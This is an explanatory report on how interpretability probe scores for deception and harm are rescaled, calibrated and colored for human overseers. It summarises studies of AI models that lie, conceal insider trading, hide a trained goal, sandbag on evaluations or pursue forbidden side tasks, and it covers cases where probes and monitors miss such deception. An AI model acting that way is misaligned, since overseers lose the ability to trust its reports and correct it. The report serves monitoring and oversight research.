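# How to display interpretability probe scores so that human overseers read them accurately

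## What does a probe report, and who has to read it?

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and returns a score for one property, such as deception or harm. Researchers want these scores because the text a model writes is weak evidence of what it is doing. A model can write a harmless answer while pursuing another goal, and its written reasoning does not always match its computation. Probes also need little extra computation, since they reuse numbers the model has already computed.

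A human overseer eventually has to read the probe's score, but rarely sees the raw number. Software usually converts it into a percentage, a bar, a colored word or a flag, and the overseer uses that display to decide whether to investigate a response, block it or let it pass. A poor display can lead the overseer to misread an accurate score.

### From activations to one number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the activations (5,120 of them in Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B, a mid-sized model from 2023). Write that list as a vector **h**. A linear probe consists of a second list of the same length, the weights **w**, and one further number, the bias *b*. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

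score = **w** · **h** + *b*

The vector **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the raw score measures how far along that direction the token lies. The raw score has no upper or lower limit. The probe in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), which is meant to detect invented content in a model's answers, uses the logistic function to convert the raw score to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. The output looks like a probability, but the share of tokens marked 0.88 that are really positive may not be 88%.

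The weights come from labeled examples. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates, say, deceptive from honest examples, and **w** is perpendicular to that boundary. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as **w**. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and logistic regression detected deception somewhat better on unfamiliar data. The two methods also score on different scales. Logistic regression puts its boundary at zero and the simpler method does not, so a raw score of 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which probe produced it.

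A response has many tokens, but an overseer usually wants one score for the whole response. Suppose a five-token answer gets the scores 0.2, 0.1, 4.0, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 1.0, the maximum is 4.0, and the last token's score is 0.4. Some probes learn during training how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio found that no single rule worked best in every case. For spotting high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token reached 0.74 to 0.77 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.69 for those that used only the last token. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), using only the last token worked best, because the sycophantic and candid replies in their data shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

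### Thresholds and error rates

The system flags every response that scores above a threshold and lets the rest through. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more innocent responses. The hit rate is the share of deceptive responses that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent responses that do. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every deceptive response scores higher than every innocent one. The base rate is the share of all responses that are deceptive. When it is low, most of the flagged responses an overseer reviews can be innocent, even if the false-positive rate is small.

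AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no information about where to set the threshold.

### How well deception probes work

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, an organization that studies scheming in AI models. It was trained on pairs of conversations in which the user asks for a fact. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, describes an honest assistant in one conversation and a deceptive one in the other. The assistant's words are identical in both and stop before the sentence becomes true or false. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the design, they are "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe gets activations from those words only, so any difference between the two sets of activations should reflect the model's intention to deceive.

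In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes of this sort on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. The AUROC for distinguishing honest from deceptive responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defense.

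They were right to be cautious, because the 1% figure describes chat in which deception never comes up. Apollo Research's short web summary, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), notes that the probe may respond partly to text *about* deception, and lists honest confessions of an earlier lie among the things that trigger it. An overseer who takes a high score to mean "this is a lie" would mistake those confessions for lies. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes.

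The hit rate also depended on how the threshold was calculated. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't match the described method. The method averages the token scores of each innocent response and sets the threshold so that 1% of those averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. Correcting the code changed only the threshold, but the hit rate on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

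In the same study, from June 2026, Cooney and colleagues first prompted 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors they tried worked better on more capable models (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71). They then trained 13 "model organisms", which are models with an implanted hidden behavior. One kind assumes that its user is a woman, chooses French word endings to match, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Most detectors did badly on the model organisms. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest responses that the detector doesn't flag, so 0.5 is again chance.

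| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that judges the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

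In the Apollo-style row, the flags on trained lies were little better than chance, but the AUROC was 0.75, so the lies still tended to score higher than the honest answers. An overseer who saw only the flags would have learned almost nothing, but comparing scores across responses would have given them some useful information, at least for choosing which transcripts to open first.

Larger probes have since regained much of the lost performance. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained several designs on 163,016 labeled transcripts, including a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the June study. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for one that secretly underperforms at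 mathematics. In simulated office and coding work, where some AI agents pursued a forbidden side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and beat language-model monitors that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The researchers say false positives are likely to be a problem in real deployments.

Low scores can also mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe separated these denials from honest ones almost perfectly. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model denied the same goal, but the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that in its free-customer role the model does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a color marking such a denial as honest would be accurate, but an overseer could wrongly infer from it that the model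 was never trained to pursue the goal.

### The people who read the scores

Interpretability researchers read transcripts closely, often token by token. Apollo Research published its probe's outputs for anyone to browse, and Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, offers a page for each probe with the texts that activate it most strongly and a box for testing new ones. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface in which the user pastes a conversation and sees every token scored. These readers have to decide whether the probe has detected deception or only something that often occurs with it, such as talk of lying. They can look up the threshold and the training data when a color puzzles them.

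Safety staff who triage flags have a different job. They monitor a stream of responses or agent actions, most of them innocent, and decide whether to investigate, block or allow each flagged item. Hollinsworth and colleagues urge developers to monitor every potentially risky deployment with probes. They plot one agent's score at each step against a dashed threshold line, which the score crosses at the step where the side task begins. The plot shows when the behavior started more clearly than a page of tinted words would, but it doesn't show which words drove the score.

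Lay users may see probe scores too. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to extract a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and showed each as a label with a percentage beside the chat. To avoid overwhelming people, the dashboard displayed only the top guess unless they opened a menu. The nineteen participants valued seeing the internal state, and it helped them expose biased answers, but most came from science or technology and so were not typical lay users. Users of such a dashboard decide whether to rely on an answer, correct the model's assumptions or stop using the chatbot, generally without knowing what a threshold is.

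### Words for color

Hue distinguishes red from green or blue. Lightness is how close a color is to white or black. Saturation is how vivid a color is compared with a gray of the same lightness. Pink and maroon have roughly the same hue but very different lightness.

A colormap is a rule that assigns a color to each number. A sequential colormap runs steadily between light and dark and suits scores that go from low to high. A diverging colormap uses two hues on either side of a neutral midpoint, such as blue for low, white for the middle and red for high, and implies that the midpoint is meaningful. A rainbow colormap runs through the hues of the spectrum while its lightness rises and falls. A bivariate colormap uses a single color to show two quantities, such as a score and its uncertainty. A colormap is perceptually uniform when equal steps in the data look like equal steps in color. A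 categorical palette gives each category its own hue and implies no order.

A text heatmap colors the background of each word according to its score. Bajwa and Poesio show token scores this way in red and blue. Any choice of colors also has to work for overseers with color-vision deficiency, who most often have trouble telling reds from greens.

### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to have compared ways to display deception or harm probe scores, such as a red-to-blue heatmap, a bar or a plain number, to find which one overseers read most accurately. Advice on displaying these scores therefore relies on evidence from related research.

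Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran the most closely related study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They scored a chatbot's activations for six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy, by projecting them onto a difference-of-averages direction, so each score is effectively the output of a linear probe. They displayed the scores as a sunburst, a ring of segments that each extend further out as a trait grows stronger. The 246 participants predicted how the chatbot would behave and later judged how it had behaved. Those who saw a sunburst did better than those who saw none by about a third of a standard deviation, and those whose sunburst updated with each turn did better than those with a static one by a similar margin. The experiment varied whether and when people saw the scores, but did not compare colors or shapes.

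*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found that people who designed chatbots while viewing a sunburst chart trusted the system more than people without one, but did not revise their designs any differently.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers from a language model. The model's uncertainty was shown as a single bar, a diagram of reasoning steps, a word heatmap, or not at all. The heatmap made people agree with the model more often, the diagram made them check outside sources less, and no display reliably improved accuracy. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so we cannot attribute the differences to the visual format alone.

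*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata et al., 2026) avoided that problem by using the same language-model flags in every highlighted version. Twelve people answered questions about documents with 78.1% accuracy without highlights, 84.4% with one highlight color, 87.5% with separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences, and 86.9% when explanations accompanied the colors. They ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, so overseers' preferences are a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. The flags were right for about 97% of sentences, which a deception probe in the field may not match.

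Experiments on how people read colored maps and charts, research on how operators respond to alarms that are often false, and studies of people who receive an AI's verdict on whether someone is lying are less closely related. The color experiments measure perception precisely, but their participants don't have to accuse anyone. People in the alarm and lie-judgment studies do have to act or make an accusation, though usually in response to a simple signal or verdict rather than a graded score.

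## What must happen to a raw score before it is drawn?

A raw score can be any number, but a screen has a limited range of shades and lengths. Display software therefore must map some score to the palest color and another to the strongest, and the probe doesn't determine which scores those are. If a developer doubles a probe's weights, bias and threshold, the probe flags exactly the same responses, but every raw score doubles. In practice, the size of raw scores depends on the size of the weights, which varies with training details such as the penalty on large weights, and on the size of the activations, which varies with the layer and the model.

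Karny and colleagues had this problem with their sunburst chart of chatbot traits. They divided each score by the length of the trait's direction, so that doubling the weights would not change the score, but the scores for different traits were still on very different scales.

### Five rescalings of one honest response

An honest response of five tokens might have raw scores of −2.1, −1.8, −2.4, −1.5 and −2.0, with a threshold of +1.0. Every score is far below the threshold, as is the mean of −1.96, so an overseer who glances at this response should see nothing alarming.

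There are five common ways to rescale the scores. Write *s* for the raw score.

- Min–max within the response: (*s* − lowest score in the response) / (highest − lowest).
- Min–max over a fixed range: (*s* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*), where the developer chooses *L* and *U* once, from a reference set, and keeps them for every response. Here *L* is −4 and *U* is +4.
- Standard score: (*s* − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean score of innocent traffic and σ its standard deviation.
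- Percentile: the percentage of innocent scores that are no higher than *s*.
- Calibrated probability: 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)), where *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to labeled examples.

For the last three, we assume that scores on innocent tokens follow a normal distribution with mean −2.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and that the fitted curve has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.5.

| Raw score | Min–max, this response | Fixed range, −4 to +4 | Standard score | Percentile | Fitted probability |
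|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.1 | 46 | 0.8% |
| −1.8 | 0.67 | 0.28 | +0.2 | 58 | 2.0% |
| −2.4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 34 | 0.3% |
| −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | +0.5 | 69 | 4.7% |
| −2.0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 50 | 1.1% |
| +1.0 (threshold) | off the scale | 0.63 | +3.0 | 99.9 | 98.9% |

Nobody seems to have compared these rescalings in tests with overseers, but we can use arithmetic to work out what information each one keeps and loses.

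### Scaling within the response

Min–max scaling within the response gives the token at −1.5 the full color only because its four neighbors scored lower. On the fixed range, the same token maps to 0.31, about half the threshold's value on that scale.

Scaling within the response preserves the ranking of the tokens and the relative size of the gaps between their scores, but it removes the overall level. If 6 were added to each of the five scores, they would become 3.9, 4.2, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.0, all far above the threshold, but the picture would stay the same. An overseer could not tell the honest response from the deceptive one, and each would show one word at full strength.

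In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (July 2025), Shah, Angeline and colleagues trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and displayed the scores as a heatmap, coloring each word from white through pink to red. They passed the scores through the logistic function, then rescaled them within each prompt and layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This rescaling can make a low score look high. For example, the logistic function turns a raw score of −1.5 into 0.18, but if that is the highest value in the prompt at that layer, min–max rescaling raises it to 1.

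The employment-scam heatmap highlighted sensible phrases, such as "confidential company databases", in a handwritten prompt that combined several kinds of harm. But it would also show a fully red word in a prompt about gardening.

Many harmless words also scored high before any rescaling. Across 300 prompts, the ten top-scoring words for employment scams at one layer included "stopped" (0.96), "say" (0.94) and "top" (0.93). The weapons probe scored "the" (0.94) above "terrorism" (0.88). These lists include only the highest scores, so they don't show how often an ordinary word scores high. But the probes were weak outside their training data, with a mean accuracy of 0.65 on unfamiliar data compared with 0.90 on held-out prompts. Shah and colleagues trained them on all the tokens of harmful prompts, so words like "the" may have counted as examples of harm.

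The paper gives these harmless, high-scoring words as a reason to normalize, but normalization can't fix the problem. Min–max never changes the order of the words, so wherever "the" outscores "terrorism", "the" is still drawn redder.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) also applies min–max scaling to a detector's scores before mapping them to colors from blue to red. Its diagrams fill each token's marker with the predicted color and give the border the color of the true label, so a reader can see where the detector is wrong, but this isn't possible for live traffic, which has no true labels.

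It also helps to color scores only inside a mask, as Bajwa and Poesio do in the per-token figures they published in October 2026. In their example of a deception training pair, the mask covers 7 of 56 tokens, all in the assistant's reply. The system prompt stays uncolored because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe could get the answer right just by reacting to that word. Masking also keeps the system prompt's scores from setting the ends of the color scale.

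Within the mask, the scaling is still relative to each response. The figures standardize the values by their spread within the mask, so a response whose scores barely vary can look as varied as one with large swings. The live interface centers the color on the mean of the probed tokens. In the five-token example that mean is −1.96, so the tokens at −1.8 and −1.5 would turn red and the other three blue. Almost any response will get some red, because unless all its scores are equal, at least one must be above their mean. Red here means "above this response's average", which is a much weaker claim than "deceptive". The interface does show a note above the text that the scores are centered, and it shows the raw score when the user hovers over a token.

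Local scaling still shows which words raised the score, which researchers often want to know. In Bajwa and Poesio's screenshot, a user asks whether to quit a job and the assistant agrees enthusiastically. The strongest red is on "Yes, of course", where one would hope a sycophancy probe reacts. This is useful to a researcher who already knows the response is sycophantic, but someone triaging unknown responses needs to know how high the scores are in absolute terms, which the colors don't show.

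Another of their figures uses green to show the weight that one of their probes learned to give each token. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In one sycophantic reply, the token that echoed the user's false answer received 0.38. Dark green therefore marks a token that counts heavily, not necessarily one that scores high for sycophancy. The figure also standardizes the weights within the mask, so a weight of 0.05 in a long reply could look as dark as 0.38 in a short one. The panel's header gives the largest raw weight, so a careful reader can tell the two cases apart.

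### Choosing a reference set

A fixed range preserves the order of the scores and the gaps between them, keeps the threshold at the same point on the scale, and lets an overseer compare responses. But it makes small differences hard to see. The five honest tokens, which score between 0.20 and 0.31, would look almost the same. This suits triage but hides detail that a researcher may want.

The developer also has to choose sensible endpoints for the scale. Karny and colleagues, in their chatbot-design study, used a language model to help write 50 synthetic prompts per trait, half meant to express the trait as strongly as possible and half its opposite. They divided positive scores by the highest score these prompts reached, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. The scaled scores run from −1 to 1, and a raw score of zero remains zero.

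Dividing positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the size of the lowest can give the two halves of the scale different units. If the highest score is 5 and the lowest is −2, a raw score of +1 becomes 0.2 but −1 becomes −0.5. The same displayed value on two traits means only that both scores are equally far toward the extremes in the synthetic prompts, not that the behaviors are equally likely or equally well measured. The chart draws all traits the same way, although some are measured better than others. When the researchers asked for prompts at five levels of each trait, the level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in score for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination.

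Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts produced larger scores even when the meaning was the same, so they varied the length of their synthetic prompts from one to five sentences. The most extreme scores probably came from the short prompts, so a long prompt written by a real user may look milder than it should. The chart's pop-up also calls the value a percentage of activation, which a lay user could easily mistake for a probability.

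*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shades each token by the model's confidence rather than a probe score, but its scaling would work for probe scores too. The paper's five case studies share a single maximum, so a shade means the same in each. The intensity scale is logarithmic, which makes small values easier to see, but equal steps in shade no longer represent equal steps in score. Anything below 3% of full intensity gets no color. A similar floor would suit probe displays, since faint tints add clutter but no useful information.

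A standard score is the number of standard deviations a token's score lies above or below the mean for innocent traffic. Like the fixed range, it is a linear rescaling. It gives probes with different raw scales a common unit, so deception and harm scores could share a legend. The unit is easy to overinterpret because the rarity of a given score depends on the shape of the distribution. On a bell curve, about one innocent score in 740 lies three or more standard deviations above the mean, but with other shapes the share can be as high as one in ten.

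The reference scores must also be the same kind as the displayed scores. The threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found came from mixing single-token scores with averages over whole responses, and the same error can occur in a display. Averages vary less than single-token scores. If the averages of innocent responses had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1.0, the token at −1.5 would appear 1.7 standard deviations above normal instead of 0.5.

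Percentiles don't depend on the shape of the distribution. At the 99th percentile, one innocent token in a hundred scores higher, so the overseer can read the false-positive rate directly from the number. But percentiles spread innocent traffic evenly over the whole scale. If color strength follows the percentile, an innocent response of 200 tokens will have about 20 in the strongest tenth of the colors, and our harmless token at −1.5 will get 69% of full strength. A percentile scale also has the least resolution where an overseer has to make a decision. The threshold is at 99.9 and a score of +4 is at almost exactly 100, so the two look identical.

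One solution is to take the percentiles from harmful text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) records the highest token score in each harmful exchange of a test set, then displays for any token the share of those peaks that fall below its score. If a token gets 30%, a threshold set at its score would miss 30% of the harmful exchanges. Most innocent tokens should get values near zero, because they usually score below the peak of even the weakest harmful exchange.

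The figures show that an older probe reacted to "Neo-Ebola" and wrongly flagged a novelist's request for names for fictional diseases. The researchers' new probe did not flag it. Most of the probes also wrongly flagged questions about strategy in a game about spreading a virus.

He et al. smooth the scores before plotting them. Each smoothed score is 0.1 times the current token's score plus 0.9 times the previous smoothed score. A single spike appears at a tenth of its height, and about half of that remains seven tokens later. If words were colored by these smoothed scores, the color would continue past the word that caused the spike, and a reader who didn't know about the smoothing could blame the wrong word.

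### When is a percentage a probability?

A calibrated probability is the easiest of these numbers for most readers to understand, but it takes the most work to justify. The usual method is Platt scaling, which Platt developed in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. It fits the two numbers *a* and *b* to labeled examples, preferably ones not used to train the probe.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an optional refinement for small samples. It replaces the fit's usual targets of 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones with (*N*₊ + 1)/(*N*₊ + 2) and 1/(*N*₋ + 2), where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With eight deceptive examples, the target for those examples is 0.9. This keeps the curve from becoming a near-vertical step when a few examples happen to separate perfectly.

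*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses the log-odds of an existing confidence score as the curve's input, so that an already calibrated score passes through unchanged. For a probe that ends in a logistic function, the log-odds are the raw score. Each probe needs its own curve. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a separate one for every probe on data reserved for fitting.

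Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. But it flattens both ends of the scale. For example, raw scores of 4 and 8 both become 100%.

Researchers often use expected calibration error to measure how well calibrated the resulting probabilities are. To compute it, they sort cases into bins by predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that are actually positive, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. In *NEXUS* (2026), Platt scaling reduced this error from 0.085 to 0.013 for a scorer that rates the risk of AI agents' actions, though on only 128 test cases.

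Linear probes can be badly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four small models to detect whether a medical answer is correct. They tested each probe on the same facts in four writing styles (textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang). The mean calibration error was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135, but only one of the 16 combinations of model and style got below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve, reduced the error only to 0.234, probably because the calibration sample was small. A staircase would also be awkward to draw, since the color would jump at each step and stay the same in between.

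The best cutoff in that study depended on the writing style. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical shorthand and 0.04 on slang. AUROC varied much less, falling from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles. The probe could therefore still rank answers to some extent in every style, but the same color on a fixed scale would have meant something different in each. These probes judged medical facts, and deception probes may behave differently, but a developer should check whether the best cutoff shifts with style before showing scores as percentages.

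Calibration can't repair a wrong ranking. On one statistics question, the probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling moved these to 0.795 and 0.249, so an overseer would see less confidence in the wrong answer but would still see it scored above the right one.

The probability also depends on the base rate. Suppose the curve in the five-token example was fitted to equal numbers of deceptive and innocent examples. It turns a score of +1.0 into 98.9%, or odds of about 90 to 1. If only 1% of real traffic is deceptive, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 90 to 99, or 48%. A developer who knew the base rate was 1% could correct for this by subtracting 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, from *b*, but nobody knows how often deployed models deceive. For deception scores, a false-positive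 rate measured on innocent traffic is therefore easier to defend than a probability.

A probability also refers to the unit that was labeled. Most training sets label whole responses as deceptive or honest, so "80% deceptive" can be meaningful for a response, but it has no clear meaning for a single word in it, such as "the".

### Outliers and the legend

If a sixth token with a raw score of +8 is added to the example, min–max scaling within the response lowers the token at −1.5 from 1.00 to 0.09. A token at +1.5, which is above the threshold, would reach only 0.38, so a single extreme value can make a suspicious word look pale.

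Clipping prevents this by giving every score above *U* the full color and every score below *L* the palest one. The colors no longer distinguish +4 from +8, but an overseer would probably investigate either score and can hover to see the raw number.

Developers often set the limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set. That set should include deceptive examples, or the developer should extend the range well past the threshold by hand. With only the innocent traffic assumed above, the range would run from −4.3 to +0.3 and end below the threshold, so a harmless token at +0.5 would look exactly like one at +4.

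The legend can stay the same only if the scale is fixed. When scores are scaled within each response, the raw score shown as full red changes, and the overseer would have to reread the legend for each item. Kamei and colleagues include a legend that explains each highlight color in their interface, which takes few words when the colors stand for categories. A graded probe score needs a bar with numbers at both ends, a mark at the threshold and labels showing that the ends are open, such as "4 or more". The legend should also name the traffic used to calculate any standard score or percentile.

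Developers have to recompute the color scale's limits whenever they retrain the probe, move it to another layer or update the model. If retraining doubles the probe's weights and the legend still runs from −4 to +4, a token that used to score 2 now scores 4 and gets the full color, even though the response is the same.

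## What makes a color scale perceptually uniform?

A color scale is perceptually uniform if a given difference in score looks equally large anywhere on the scale. Once a developer has fixed the two ends of the scale, each displayed score becomes a position between 0 and 1, and the colormap gives that position a color. Even a scale that looks smooth can distort the scores, because two words with the same difference in score may look identical at one end and sharply different at the other. The evidence on how to build uniform scales comes from color science and from tests with maps and striped patterns, not from probe displays.

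### Measuring how different two colors look

A screen mixes red, green and blue light, and programmers usually specify a color by the amount of each. Equal changes in those amounts don't look equal. At full strength, green is 2.72 times as light as blue, and red is 1.65 times as light as blue, as Waters, Walker and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploiting Colorimetry for Fidelity in Data Visualization*.

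CIELAB, an international standard from 1976, describes colors in a way that is closer to how people see them. It gives each color three coordinates. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. Grays have an a\* and b\* of zero. The distance between two colors in this space, ΔE, approximates how different they look:

ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²)

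Waters and colleagues give 2.3 as the smallest ΔE that most people notice. Suppose a gray scale runs from L\* = 95 at a raw score of −4 to L\* = 35 at +4. This covers a ΔE of 60, or 7.5 for each unit of raw score, so the smallest difference in score that most people would notice is about 0.3. When the five honest tokens in the earlier example are sorted by score, neighbors differ by at most 0.3, or a ΔE of 2.25, so most people couldn't tell them apart. The highest and lowest differ by a ΔE of 6.75, which is visible but slight.

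### Speed along the path

Each color is a point in CIELAB, so a colormap is a path through the space. Bujack, Turton and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* to give exact definitions to terms that designers had used loosely. Let *t* be the position along the scale, from 0 to 1. The local speed is the color difference between two neighboring samples divided by the distance between their positions:

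*v* = ΔE / Δ*t*

Discriminative power, *D*, is the mean of the local speeds, so a scale with a high *D* makes small differences in score easy to see on average. Uniformity, *U*, is the variance of the speeds. Despite its name, a lower *U* means a more uniform scale, and a perfectly uniform scale has a *U* of zero.

Take two scales with four colors each, at equal steps in the data, so that Δ*t* is one third.

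| Scale | ΔE, first step | ΔE, second step | ΔE, third step | *D* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 20 | 2 | 18 | 40 | 584 |
| Even | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 40 | 0 |

The two scales have the same discriminative power, but the even one shows an overseer much more clearly which scores should be flagged. If the scale covers raw scores from −4 to +4, the four colors fall at −4, −1.33, +1.33 and +4. With a threshold of +1.0, the first two scores are harmless and the last two should be flagged. On the uneven scale, the colors for −1.33 and +1.33 differ by only 2, so most people would see a harmless word and a flagged one as the same color. They would also see a large difference between −4 and −1.33, even though both scores are harmless. On the even scale, the colors for −1.33 and +1.33 differ by almost six times the smallest visible amount.

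Variance also depends on how large the color differences are overall. If we halve every difference on the uneven scale, *U* falls from 584 to 146, although the scale is just as uneven. *Color Maker* (2024), which describes a tool for designing accessible colormaps, therefore divides the standard deviation of the steps by their mean. On this measure, the uneven scale scores 0.74 both before and after the halving, and the even scale scores 0.

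### Why lightness should change in one direction

Neither *D* nor *U* shows whether a scale doubles back on itself, because speed has no direction. A scale that goes from white to black and back at a constant speed has a *U* of zero, but it gives scores of 0.3 and 0.7 the same gray. Bujack and colleagues therefore treat order as a separate property.

Lightness is the most natural way to show order. People can see which of two grays is darker without a legend, but green doesn't look like more or less than red. Kovesi (2015) shows in *Good Colour Maps* how a rainbow scale confuses the order. It amounts to three shorter scales, blue to yellow, red to yellow and red to pink, each of which gets lighter along its length. The middle one has to be reversed to join them, so lightness rises, falls and rises again. A reader who takes lighter to mean higher will misjudge the order of values between yellow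 and red.

People also see fine detail mostly through differences in lightness. Kovesi made a scale with a constant L\* of 70, in which only the hue changed, and used it to draw a pattern of narrow waves. The waves almost disappeared, even though the colors were evenly spaced in CIELAB.

A diverging scale from blue through white to red gets lighter up to the midpoint and then darker. Kovesi found that the sudden reversal at white looks like an edge in the data, and that fine structure near the midpoint is hard to see because values just above and below it get pale reds and pale blues of about the same lightness. Smoothing the reversal removes the false edge but leaves a small region with little contrast. A scale from blue through gray to yellow avoids the reversal because it gets lighter all the way.

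### Flat spots and false edges

Many of the scales that came with commercial software had similar faults at other points. Designers had often drawn them as straight lines between a few colors in red, green and blue coordinates. In the typical rainbow scale that Kovesi plotted, the colors bunch together in the greens and reds, and the path bends sharply at cyan, yellow and red. Where the colors bunch together, the score changes but the color hardly does. Kovesi found flat spots of this kind wide enough to hide a feature spanning a tenth of the data range, which would be 0.8 on a scale from −4 to +4. At a sharp bend, a steady rise in the data looks like a sudden jump.

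In a text heatmap, if the colors barely change across scores near the threshold, the overseer could miss a word that should worry them. If the color changes sharply between two nearly equal scores, a suspicious phrase could seem to start where there is no real change.

Kovesi's test image makes both faults easy to find. It is a steady ramp from the lowest value to the highest, overlaid with narrow waves whose height is a tenth of the range. The waves fade to nothing at the bottom of the image. On a good scale, the waves are equally visible from left to right, and the plain ramp at the bottom shows no bands. Developers could use this image to check a probe display's colors before showing the display to anyone.

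### How to build a uniform scale

Kovesi's method for evening out a scale starts with any path through CIELAB and takes these steps:

1. Pick a number of points along the path and calculate the lightness difference between each point and the next.
2. Add up the differences along the path.
3. Divide the total into equal parts and find the position on the path where each part ends.
4. Use the colors at those positions as the new scale, then repeat the process to remove small errors.

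If the differences in the uneven example are all differences in lightness, the running totals are 0, 20, 22 and 40, and the new colors belong at 0, 13.3, 26.7 and 40. The flat stretch used to take up a third of the scale, but it contains only 2 of the 40 units of contrast, so it shrinks to 5%. The method fails on a path with a long stretch of constant lightness because it shrinks that stretch to almost nothing, which can leave an abrupt change of hue.

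The simplest uniform scale is a straight line between two points in CIELAB. Waters and colleagues explain that a spiral around the lightness axis gives more contrast because the path is longer, while lightness still rises at a constant rate. For example, if lightness rises by 60 and the color coordinates travel a distance of 45, the path is √(60² + 45²) = 75 units long, a quarter longer than a gray scale with the same lightness range. Readers who can't tell the hues apart, or who print the display in gray, still have the full range of lightness.

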